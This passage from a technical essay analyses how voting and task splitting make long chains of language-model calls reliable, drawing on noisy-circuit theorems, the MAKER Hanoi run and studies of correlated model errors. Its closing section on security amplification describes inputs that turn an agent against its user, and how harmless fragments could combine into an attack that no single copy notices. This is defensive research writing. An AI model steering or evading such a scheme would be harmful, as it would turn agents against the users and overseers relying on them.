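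Their proof starts from the fact that when a function has very many inputs, some inputs must be many steps from the output, and their signal has to survive every step. Hajek and Weller showed that once *e* reaches 1/6, no three-input component restores as much of the signal as it loses. They also proved that if *e* is below 1/6, a formula can compute any yes-or-no function with an error that stays below one half by a fixed amount, however large the formula is.

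That positive result requires "reliably unreliable" components, in their phrase, which each fail with exactly the known probability *e*. The construction holds the error near one particular level, so it could stop working if components fail less often than expected. If the designer knows only that no component fails more often than *e*, the limit for formulas lies somewhere between 8.4% and 16.7%. Nobody knows the exact error rate of a language-model call, so this weaker guarantee is the closer comparison.

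Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the threshold to components with any odd number of inputs, *k*:

1/2 − 2^(*k* − 2) / (*k* × C(*k* − 1, (*k* − 1)/2))

Here C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things out of *n*. The formula again gives the failure rate at which failures cancel what a majority vote gains. That rate is 16.7% for three inputs, 23.3% for five, 27.1% for seven and about 44% for 101. This assumes that a component with more inputs fails no more often, which may not hold for a call that must read 101 answers.

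In these theorems, "reliable" means only that the error stays below one half by a fixed amount. With three-input components that fail 15% of the time, even a plain stored signal is wrong 31% of the time. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) points out that repeating the whole computation and taking a majority vote cuts the error exponentially. Starting from 31%, about 30 independent repetitions reduce it to roughly 1%. But this works only if whoever counts the final votes makes almost no mistakes, because the error floor applies to that count too.

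The known limits are looser when components may share their outputs. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains an argument by Evans and Schulman that covers this case. A component that errs with probability *e* passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2*e*)² of the information reaching it, while each level multiplies the number of paths to the output by up to *k*, the number of inputs per component. If *k*(1 − 2*e*)² is 1 or less, the extra paths cannot make up for the loss. For three inputs, this rules out reliable circuits when *e* is above 21.1%. Hajek and Weller left open whether sharing can help between 16.7% and 21.1%. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) establishes an exact limit for formulas with two-input components and reports only a conjecture that the same limit holds for circuits.

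With language-model calls, too, restoring steps have to remove at least as much error as the working steps add. The percentages above are not limits for these calls, which can read long texts and return more than one yes or no. Hajek and Weller also show that when components fail once in a thousand times, at least 0.2% of the levels must be restoring steps, and about 31% is enough.

### Where to put the votes

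In the running example, each of the 1,365 calls goes wrong 1% of the time. Suppose, pessimistically, that any wrong answer passed up the tree ruins the result. Suppose also that counting votes never goes wrong. The table compares several ways of adding copies that fail independently.

| Arrangement | Number of calls | Chance that the top answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| One call per question | 1,365 | about one in a million |
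| Three complete trees, one vote at the end | 4,095 | about four in a trillion |
| Three calls per question, a vote on each question | 4,095 | 67% |
| Five calls per question, a vote on each question | 6,825 | 98.7% |
| Seven calls per question, a vote on each question | 9,555 | 99.95% |
| Three calls per question, each with its own separate subtree | 814,359 | 99.96% |

Voting on every question and voting once at the end both take 4,095 calls, but the first raises the chance of success from one in a million to about two in three, while the second lowers it further. The final vote needs two faultless trees out of three, and there is hardly ever even one. Even if someone could recognise a faultless tree among the three, the chance would be only about three in a million. Voting on each question works because each vote needs only two good calls out of three, and a mistake on one question doesn't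 use up the spare calls for the others.

The last two rows compare the two ways von Neumann used copies. When three calls answer each question, they all read the same voted subanswers, so a wrong vote misleads all three. The risk of 0.03% per vote adds up to 33% over 1,365 votes. Giving each call its own subtree prevents this but takes about 600 times as many calls as the original tree. Using seven calls per question works almost as well and takes about a ninetieth as many calls as the separate subtrees. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) contains a similar theorem for model calls. If the right answer is the most likely one at each step by a fixed margin, the number of samples needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

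The advantage is smaller when many mistakes are harmless, but it remains. If a wrong subanswer makes the call above it wrong half the time, the original tree's top answer is wrong 43% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, one vote among three complete trees reduces that to 39%. Voting on every question reduces it to about 2%.

Engineers faced the same choice when they built computers for places where nobody could repair them. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, considered a computer that has to run for a time equal to its average time before failure. One such machine has a 37% chance of lasting that long. By their formula, three of them with a vote at the end have only a 31% chance, because voting among three copies lowers reliability when each copy works less than half the time. Dividing the machine into 60 equally reliable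 modules, and voting among three copies of each, raises the chance to 95%.

With perfect voters, smaller modules would always be better. But if the voting circuits for a module work 99.9% of the time, the best number of modules for this computer is about 1,000, which gives a 98.8% chance of success. With more modules, the added voters cause more failures than they prevent. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that a module should be about as likely to fail as the circuits that vote on its inputs. The exact number of modules matters little, since using half or twice as many raises the probability of failure by only an eighth, and 67 modules still give a 95% chance of success with much less equipment.

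For a call tree, this suggests voting on each call separately, if comparing answers is much more reliable than producing them. If the comparison fails more often than a call, it is better to vote less often, on the results of several calls together.

### Votes that fail and copies that differ

A small failure rate in the votes can undo most of the gain. In the running example with three calls per question, a vote that fails once in a thousand times lowers the chance of success from 67% to 17%, because a failure in any of the 1,365 votes can ruin the result. Lyons and Vanderkulk address this by triplicating the voters as well. If each of the three calls does its own count of the votes on the answers it uses, a bad count spoils only one call, which the other two can outvote at the next step. This raises the chance of success to about 60%. The final count is still a single vote, so the overall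 failure rate can't fall below 0.1%.

Ordinary code can count yes-or-no answers almost perfectly, so the error floor may be negligible. The floor is higher when a model has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested a vote among three language models on a practical task. Each model read a saved web page about a chemical and listed the official hazard statements on it. The vote kept every statement that a majority of the models reported. On chemicals with several statements, the results were:

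| Who answered | Wrong lists |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| The majority vote | 1 of 70 |

The vote protected the system against its weakest model, but the best model alone would have done at least as well. The test covered only nine chemicals, seven of them with several statements, and repeated each one ten times, so it gives weak evidence about small differences between the best model and the vote. Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated that a voter failing 5% of the time would largely cancel the vote's advantage over even the middle model.

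Von Neumann's formula for unequal copies shows when adding weaker ones is worthwhile. If three independent copies have error rates *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, the majority is wrong with probability

*h*₁*h*₂ + *h*₁*h*₃ + *h*₂*h*₃ − 2*h*₁*h*₂*h*₃

Even if the best copy never fails, the vote fails whenever the other two both do. If the best copy is wrong 1% of the time and the other two share the same error rate, that rate must be below about 9% for the vote to beat the best copy alone. A designer who wants different models for independence may have to accept weaker ones, and this threshold limits how much weaker they can be.

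### What the theorems take for granted

Von Neumann assumed that components fail independently, but he called it unrealistic to give them all the same constant failure rate, unaffected by inputs or past events. His restoring step also depends on the shuffle, because without it a machine may keep repeating an old mistake. For example, if a component that should send a signal at every second moment slips once, it continues in the wrong rhythm until it slips again. Copies of one language model are much less independent than his components. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes them as "a maximally correlated ensemble", and voting cannot remove the errors they share.

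**Voting works when there is one right output.** A majority component works because all three of its input lines should carry the same signal. Two good summaries of a document may have almost no sentences in common, and two good plans may conflict, so counting matching answers could reject both. Voting suited the hazard statements because each one has a standard code. Each code could be voted on separately, so two models that each omitted a different code did not make the list wrong.

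Von Neumann's model assumes that components can fail but the connections between them never do. Gács notes that the wiring von Neumann had to assume was reliable is very intricate. Gács dropped this assumption for rows of identical simple machines, where the error-correcting pattern exists only in the machines' changing states, so faults can damage it too. He showed that such a row can keep repairing its own organisation if faults are rare enough, but the construction is long and complicated.

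The theorems also assume that the original inputs reach every copy intact. In the hazard task, all three models would fail together if an earlier step had fetched the wrong web page. Call trees pose a further difficulty because each call generates its own subquestions, so the tree's structure is set during the run. Copying the calls below a bad split does not fix the split, and voting on the splits is not a simple solution, because two good ways of splitting a question may share no subquestions.

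## Voting on every step of a language-model task

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, tried voting on every call in a very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes their system, MAKER, which solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs and got all 1,048,575 moves right. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution in one go had nearly always failed beyond five or six discs.

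MAKER works through the moves in order, in a chain of about a million steps. Each call starts from the position that the previous call produced, so one wrong position ruins everything after it.

### One move per call

MAKER combines three rules:

1. Each call makes one move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The reply must give the next move and the position it leads to.
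2. MAKER samples replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.
3. MAKER throws away any reply that breaks the required format or runs past 750 tokens (word fragments), and samples again.

The format rule rejects some wrong answers as well as badly formatted ones. A position must contain each of the 20 discs exactly once, so a reply that leaves out a disc isn't counted in the vote.

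### How big a lead the vote needs

Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. With *k* = 3, the right answer might win by the sequence right, wrong, right, right, right. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winner has three more votes than the loser in both, so the first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, with the same ratio. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

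1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Each vote moves the right answer's lead forward by 2*p* − 1 on average, so a step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes.

In the running example, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the total chance of failure to about 0.14%, even if any wrong answer ruins the result. This takes an average of 3.06 calls per question, or about 4,180 in all. A fixed vote among three calls takes almost as many but fails a third of the time, because it accepts a 2–1 result where the lead rule would keep sampling. The lead rule rarely needs more than three calls, because the first three replies agree on 97% of questions.

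Each extra vote in the lead divides a step's failure rate by about *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 99 in the running example. One more vote is therefore enough for a task nearly a hundred times as long. For *n* steps and a small acceptable chance of failure *f*, the lead has to be at least about

ln(*n*/*f*) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

For the 20-disc puzzle and a 5% chance of failure, this gives:

| Error rate per reply | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
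|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 13 | 22 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *n*, and every step needs its own vote, so the total number of samples grows as *n* ln *n*. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* proves that repeated sampling can't need fewer than this, up to a constant factor, on a specially constructed family of tasks in which nothing later reveals an earlier mistake. A perfect check on each step removes the logarithm, because the system can try again until a reply passes.

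### How much work to give each call

Meyerson and colleagues also analyzed the case where each call makes *m* moves and the vote compares whole sequences. A reply then counts as a right vote only if all *m* moves are right, which has probability *p*^*m*. As *m* grows, two replies hardly ever match, and the number of replies needed to get enough matching votes grows exponentially with *m*.

With a 1% error rate per move, their formula implies that making 1,000 moves per call costs about 17,000 times as much overall as making one move per call. But 100 moves per call only about doubles the cost, and ten adds about 10%. The exponential growth matters little until calls are long enough that most contain a mistake. The formula also treats cost as proportional to the number of moves, which leaves out the cost of repeating the instructions in every prompt, so ten moves per call might well be cheaper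 in practice than one. But it also assumes that a model is as accurate on the hundredth move of a reply as on the first, which favours long calls.

### The million-move run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on randomly chosen moves. The rate changed little as the number of discs grew. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest mistakes, but the cost formula favoured gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that was much cheaper per correct move. For a 95% chance of success, the formula gave *k* = 3.

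In another test, gpt-4.1-mini attempted each of 10,000 moves twice and got none wrong both times. This was encouraging, but only weak evidence that there are no moves the model always gets wrong. If one move in 10,000 were like that, a test of this size would miss the problem 37% of the time, and the full puzzle would contain about 100 such moves.

In the full run, the vast majority of moves needed only three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, at least eight of which must have been wrong, although short replies typically had an error rate of around one in a thousand. In the two wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the bottom disc on a peg for the top one and so chose the same illegal move. It wrote down the resulting position differently each time, so the exact-match rule counted the replies as two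 different answers, which probably helped the right answer win.

If the right answer to a move gets 55% of the votes on average and one rival gets the rest, voting until one answer leads by three picks the rival 35% of the time. A single move like this can decide the whole run. One perfect run doesn't establish that the system would succeed 95% of the time, because the error rate on the worst move can be far above the average.

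The rule about discarding replies was meant to help with such moves. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The rule did more to reduce shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If the mistakes had been independent, there would have been one or two such moves at most. There were many more with a generous length limit and a program that repaired badly formatted replies, and the strict rules removed some of them.

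MAKER discards overlong replies, even though about nine in ten of them were right. This costs little when a replacement takes only one cheap call. If only a share *v* of replies survives, the total cost rises by a factor of 1/*v*. But on a task where the hardest questions need the longest working, the same rule could discard careful replies in favour of hasty ones.

### The same rule in volunteer computing

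The voting rule is older than language models. *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation* (Brun, Edwards and colleagues, 2011) proposed it for projects such as SETI@home, which send pieces of a large calculation to volunteers' computers. Some of those computers are faulty, and some owners may cheat.

Suppose each computer is right 70% of the time and the target is 97% reliability. A fixed vote takes 19 computers. Stopping as soon as one answer has ten votes gives the same reliability with an average of 14.2 computers. Stopping once an answer leads by four votes takes an average of 9.4. The drawback is delay, because the server has to wait for some results to determine whether more are needed. In simulations, Brun and colleagues found that an answer took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long as with a fixed vote. MAKER mostly avoids this delay by requesting the first three votes at the same time.

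In their analysis only the lead matters, so 106 votes to 100 is as convincing as 6 to 0. This follows from their assumption that failures depend on the computer and not on the task. The server picks computers at random, so every job has the same chance of failing. But a language model can be almost perfect on one question and hopeless on the next, so a long, close vote suggests that the question is hard.

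Suppose a designer knows nothing about a model's error rate on a yes-or-no question and so treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After a 3–0 vote, there is a 94% chance that the leading answer is the one the model gives more often. After a 10–7 vote, the chance is only 76%, though the lead is still three votes. It would make sense to require a larger lead as the number of votes grows, or to send that question to a person or a better model.

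### When the wrong answer keeps winning

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested voting with a lead of three on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A player has to swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping along a line. As in MAKER, each call made one move and the prompt supplied a strategy. The last column of the table shows their own method, LEAD. Success rates for the whole puzzle were:

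| Model and checkers per colour | Moves | One call per move | Lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

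Voting failed on Checkers Jumping puzzles thousands of times shorter than the puzzle MAKER solved. Length can't be the main reason, because GPT-5.2 did far better with 16 checkers of each colour than with 15. A few hard moves caused the failures. On Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. On Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero for most moves but above 50% for a few.

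As with majority voting, more votes make the result less reliable when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and otherwise goes to a single rival, the right answer wins 23% of the time when winning requires a lead of three votes, and under 2% when it requires a lead of ten.

The typical mistakes occurred in long rows of identical checkers, where o4-mini tended to drop one and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that MAKER's rule for discarding replies would catch such systematic errors, and they left it out of their comparison. The rule might have caught these particular mistakes, because a missing or extra checker gives the board the wrong length, which a check like MAKER's count of the discs would detect. But mistakes that leave a plausible board would still get through.

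LEAD first samples the model's next move several times and accepts the answer if all the samples agree. If they don't, it samples sequences of the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then votes on the next move using the rest. With o4-mini and 13 checkers of each colour, this raised success from 0% to 76% and used almost five times as many tokens as plain voting. The longer sequences accounted for part of the gain, but starting from two positions mattered more, since success fell back to 0% without it.

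LEAD still relies on disagreement between votes to signal a possible error. With 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer in every vote, so Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first-round votes to 70. That brought the cost to about 21 times that of plain voting.

### Tasks without a ready-made recipe

The million-move run was close to an ideal case for voting. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a strategy with two rules: move the smallest disc one peg clockwise on every other turn, and make the only other legal move in between. Each step had exactly one right answer, which a program could match character by character. A short piece of ordinary code also solves the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this but say they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a very long plan, not whether it can devise one. The result is good evidence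 that a model can carry out such a plan.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) offers some support from a second exact task, computing an MD5 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) through 196 dependent operations. One copy of the model gpt-oss-120b directed the calculation, and a majority vote among three fresh samples supplied each result. The system could compute the hash without a calculator. Like the first task, this one has a fully specified procedure.

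Meyerson and colleagues also tried a recursive version that has to find its own way of splitting a problem. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes several ways to split the question into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the answers.
2. Further calls vote on which proposal to use.
3. The system solves both parts in the same way, down to a fixed depth.
4. The model proposes several combined answers, and further calls vote again.

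With gpt-4.1-mini and a depth of five, this system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit pairs right at the highest values of *k*. It is much closer to a call tree than the Hanoi run was, and it shows one way to vote on splits that don't match word for word. It also takes many calls, with every split at *k* = 3 needing at least 16, not counting the work on the two parts. Meyerson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and multiplication still has a single right answer that anyone can check.

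On messier tasks, splitting the work as finely as possible can be a mistake. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared five ways of dividing up decisions about value-added tax. The two with the broadest calls produced 49 and 56 wrong results, and two intermediate ones produced 34 each. Narrower calls removed most of the mistakes about which jurisdiction applied, but the finest division still produced 46 wrong results. Of those, 39 first went wrong at the last step, where one narrow call had to reconcile everything before it.

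A handover from one model call to the next can lose information. In the Hanoi puzzle, the list of discs contains everything the next call needs, but a summary of half-finished accounts may leave something out. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) weigh this loss against the mistakes a model makes as its context fills up. In their illustrative example, a model reconciles a ledger of 100 transactions. Each handover has a 2% chance of spoiling the work, and the error rate per transaction climbs from about 1% to 19% if a single call handles all 100. The chance of finishing without a mistake is then about 5% with one transaction per call, 16% with five, and 0.002% with all 100 in one call.

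They then measured both effects for one model on a real ledger task and predicted that splitting the task into calls of five transactions would work better than a single long call once there were more than about ten transactions. They tested totals of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and the shorter calls did better each time. Voting would make smaller calls more advantageous by correcting slips within each one, but it can't restore a detail that the previous summary left out.

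## Checking whether the copies make the same mistakes

Voting corrects a mistake only if most of the other voters avoid it. Suppose ten people tell the neighbour that the pharmacy closes on Saturday afternoons, and all ten heard it from one man who says he saw the sign. He gets such things right 90% of the time, and each of the ten has a separate 10% chance of reversing what he said. One person's report is therefore right 82% of the time. If open and closed were equally likely beforehand, a second report that agrees raises the probability to 89%. The other eight raise it only to 90%, because they are evidence of what the man said, not of whether he was right. If the ten were each right 82% of the time but made their errors independently, their agreement would give odds of nearly four million to one that the pharmacy closes.

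The neighbour could ask the ten where they heard it. If they don't remember, or if the voters are language models, she has to look at their mistakes instead.

### Tracing a mistake to its source

Scholars who edit ancient texts use shared errors to work out which manuscripts have a common source. The original is usually lost, and the surviving manuscripts are copies of copies. If two manuscripts share a distinctive error, they probably descend from one manuscript that already contained it. A shared correct reading is little evidence of a closer relationship, since two careful scribes working separately would both have it.

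A shared error is much stronger evidence of a shared intermediate manuscript than agreement on the correct word, as some invented figures show. Suppose a manuscript gets a given word wrong 1% of the time, and there are 20 equally likely wrong readings. Two manuscripts with separate lines of descent will have the same error at that word 1 time in 200,000. Two faithful copies of the same intermediate manuscript will have the same error 1 time in 100. A shared error is therefore 2,000 times as likely if there was a shared intermediate, while agreement on the correct word is only 1.01 times as likely.

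Editors give less weight to errors that scribes often make independently, such as skipping from one occurrence of a word to the next. They also have trouble classifying a copy made from several manuscripts, because it can carry errors from more than one family.

When ten scribes separately misread the same confusing abbreviation, their shared error distorts a vote among the copies as much as an error inherited from a common source, even though it is not evidence of how the copies are related.

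### How often language models share an error

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on language models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so random picks would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

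Two models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, looked very much like copies of a single manuscript. They were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Such matches make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Laplace showed that two witnesses who name the same ticket as the one drawn from an urn of many tickets are almost certainly right if they err independently. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and fail independently of each other. If they give the same wrong answer in 13% of the cases where both are wrong, about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. At 42%, that share rises to about 7%. It would be higher if the models also tended to fail on the same questions.

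More accurate models had more errors in common. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models one standard deviation more accurate than average match on their errors 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models do. Having the same developer adds only about two points. On Hugging Face, a shared developer adds more than accuracy does, almost seven points compared with five.

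Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also reflects whether models fail on the same questions. It starts from how often two models agree and removes what chance would produce:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues also count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and account for the probability each model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this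 trend.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. If a key is wrong, models that know the right answer are all marked as making the same error, and better models know the right answer more often. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, which faulty keys could cause. But at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option on only seven of those questions, so easy questions with faulty keys probably account for few of the 160.

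Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, though some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

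### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Let *r* be the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always fail together. If each voter is wrong with probability *q* overall, and with probability *w* on questions that another voter has got wrong, then

*r* = (*w* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

When mistakes are rare, *r* is close to *w*, the chance that a second voter fails where the first did.

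The correlation determines how much the share of right votes varies from question to question. For *n* voters who are each right with probability *p*, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that share as

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For independent voters, *r* is 0 and the last factor disappears. The variance for correlated voters is therefore the same as it would be for a smaller number of independent ones, namely

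*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the effective number of votes. At *r* = 0.3, ten votes count as about 2.7 and a hundred count as 3.26. Adding more votes never raises the effective number above 1/*r*, which is 3.33.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. Each model read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The nine models voting together were right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On three other sets of questions, the best single model beat the group by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, though choosing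 the best model requires knowing the right answers.

Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that this figure would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because many pairs were ambiguous and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But on a test with fixed answers, the nine votes counted as only 1.99 independent votes.

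The effective number is exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide to a majority vote. According to *Odds Law* (2026), the majority of a very large group is wrong on exactly the questions that each member is more likely to get wrong than right. In each of the table's three sets of yes-or-no questions, a voter is right 80% of the time on average and *r* is 0.3.

| How the questions divide | Error of a very large majority |
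|---|---|
| Voters are right 55% of the time on 43% of questions, and 99% on the rest | 0% |
| Voters are always wrong on 7% of questions, and right 86% of the time on the rest | 7% |
| Voters are right 45% of the time on 28% of questions, and 94% on the rest | 28% |

A majority of three independent voters with the same accuracy would be wrong about 10% of the time. The effective number therefore overstates the error rate for the first two sets and greatly understates it for the third. In the third set, a single voter, who is wrong 20% of the time, does better than any large group.

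*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates the lowest error rate that majority voting can reach with real models, assuming that a shared influence with a bell-curve distribution makes them fail together. If each model is right 80% of the time, the correlations measured between open-weight models from different families imply that the majority would keep between 21% and 90% of a single model's error rate, however many models voted. The majority would then be wrong between about 4% and 18% of the time, a range too wide to be useful without measurements of the particular models.

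The ceiling of 1/*r* also assumes that every pair of voters is about equally correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns against treating it as a general limit when correlations vary between pairs. Kohli's ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so his claim that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 effective votes is too strong. A panel chosen for its low correlations might exceed that number.

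### When more votes make the answer worse

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how a jury's accuracy changes as it grows, if its members vote independently on a yes-or-no question. When each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of an 11-person jury is right 75% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury is right 98% of the time. When each juror is right less than half the time, a single juror is more accurate than the majority of any larger jury. For example, if each juror is right 40% of the time, the majorities of the same two juries are right only 25% and 2% of the time.

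A model that is very accurate on average can still be wrong more than half the time on a few questions. Combining copies of it makes failure on those questions even more likely. One reader raised this objection to Christiano's proposal for reliability amplification, which starts from agents that each have a small chance of failing. MAKER's repeated failures on a few individual moves suggest that such questions occur even in very regular tasks.

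Suppose that every copy gets the same 0.5% of the calls in the running example wrong, and that voting removes all other mistakes. If any wrong answer ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.995^1,365, or about 0.1%, however many votes the designer takes. The designer can't detect this problem from the average error rate.

The loss is smaller, but still large, if many wrong answers are harmless. If a wrong subanswer makes the call above it wrong half the time, the 0.5% of questions that always fail make the top answer wrong 26% of the time, compared with about 2% for three votes per question when errors are independent. Even 26% may be too low, because the caller is usually a copy of the same model and may accept the wrong subanswer as readily as the copies below did. This problem is separate from the clustering of errors along one path.

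### What makes the errors differ

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company had correlations only 0.05 higher than other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. A panel of seven models, made up of the best judge from each company, provided 1.93 effective votes. Goel and colleagues add that choosing models with different internal designs may not be enough either. People seem to share fewer errors. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

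Kohli's panel stayed at about 2.2 effective votes after rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' output more random. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The shared errors therefore don't depend on one particular prompt. But all nine models received the same change each time, so a panel might still do better if each member had a different prompt. LEAD's results on Checkers Jumping give some reason to think so, since much of its gain came from starting the model from two different positions.

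Weighting the votes more cleverly did little. Kohli found that the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. Removing a member sometimes helped more. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends using better individual models, or grounding answers in outside material, rather than relying on consensus. Outside material should help with misconceptions because a statute book or a calculator doesn't share the model's mistakes. But it can also become a new source of shared mistakes. If every copy consults the same outdated statute, they will all give the same outdated answer, so the copies need to find their evidence separately.

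### Security amplification

Christiano considered a harder case, in which an input he calls an attack turns an otherwise helpful agent against its user. For example, a clever argument might persuade a person to sabotage the group she works with, and the same argument would also persuade ten copies of her. He uses the term "security amplification" for combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

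His proposal is to restrict each call to small, simple inputs:

1. Choose a measure of how complex a question is. Christiano suggests asking how unlikely a person would be to come up with it at random, though he doesn't think this is the right definition.
2. Split every question into simpler ones until the pieces are too simple to split further.
3. Check that these smallest pieces are simpler than the simplest attack that works on one person.

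If all three steps succeed, no single copy ever receives a complex attack in one piece. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. In Christiano's scheme, no copy would read the whole sentence containing that phrase. A different copy would hold each word and answer questions about it, and other copies would work out the meaning from those answers. Repeating the process with groups in place of individuals is supposed to make the simplest successful attack more complex each time.

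Splitting questions can make them simpler because many different questions lead to the same subquestion. For example, asking when an event happened could help answer whether it caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. The subquestion does not include the original question, so an attacker has less control over what the copy reads.

Christiano thought that people could test the smallest questions directly. Ten people trying one question every 30 seconds could test about two million a year, and if they made some effort to look for bad ones, their search could be equivalent to testing 100 million random questions. He would then feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions contained no attack, but he would not assume this of 10^30 questions.

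Small inputs should make it hard for anyone to trigger a failure on purpose. A dangerous phrase could still come up by accident, but voting can correct the resulting errors if they are rare and occur in different places.

Limiting each copy to small pieces makes the system less capable. A translator uses knowledge of French that she can't put into words and can apply only by reading whole sentences. If no copy may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and if the work is split finely enough, the system may know no French at all and have to look words up in a dictionary. Christiano accepted this, hoping the system could learn such skills again from outside sources. In 2018 he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his general approach was doomed. According to *Prize for probable problems*, half the money went to Wei Dai, for arguing that an agent that sees only small pieces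 may also fail to learn how to be helpful and how to leave its user in control.

Eric Langlois argued in another prize-winning objection that protecting each copy may not protect the system. Many simple rules can carry out any computation when combined, and attackers on ordinary computers exploit this by combining harmless fragments of a program's own code. In the same way, an input might lead a group of copies through a harmful computation even though each copy handles only a harmless step. William Saunders added that small inputs make such an attack harder to notice, because no copy receives enough of it.

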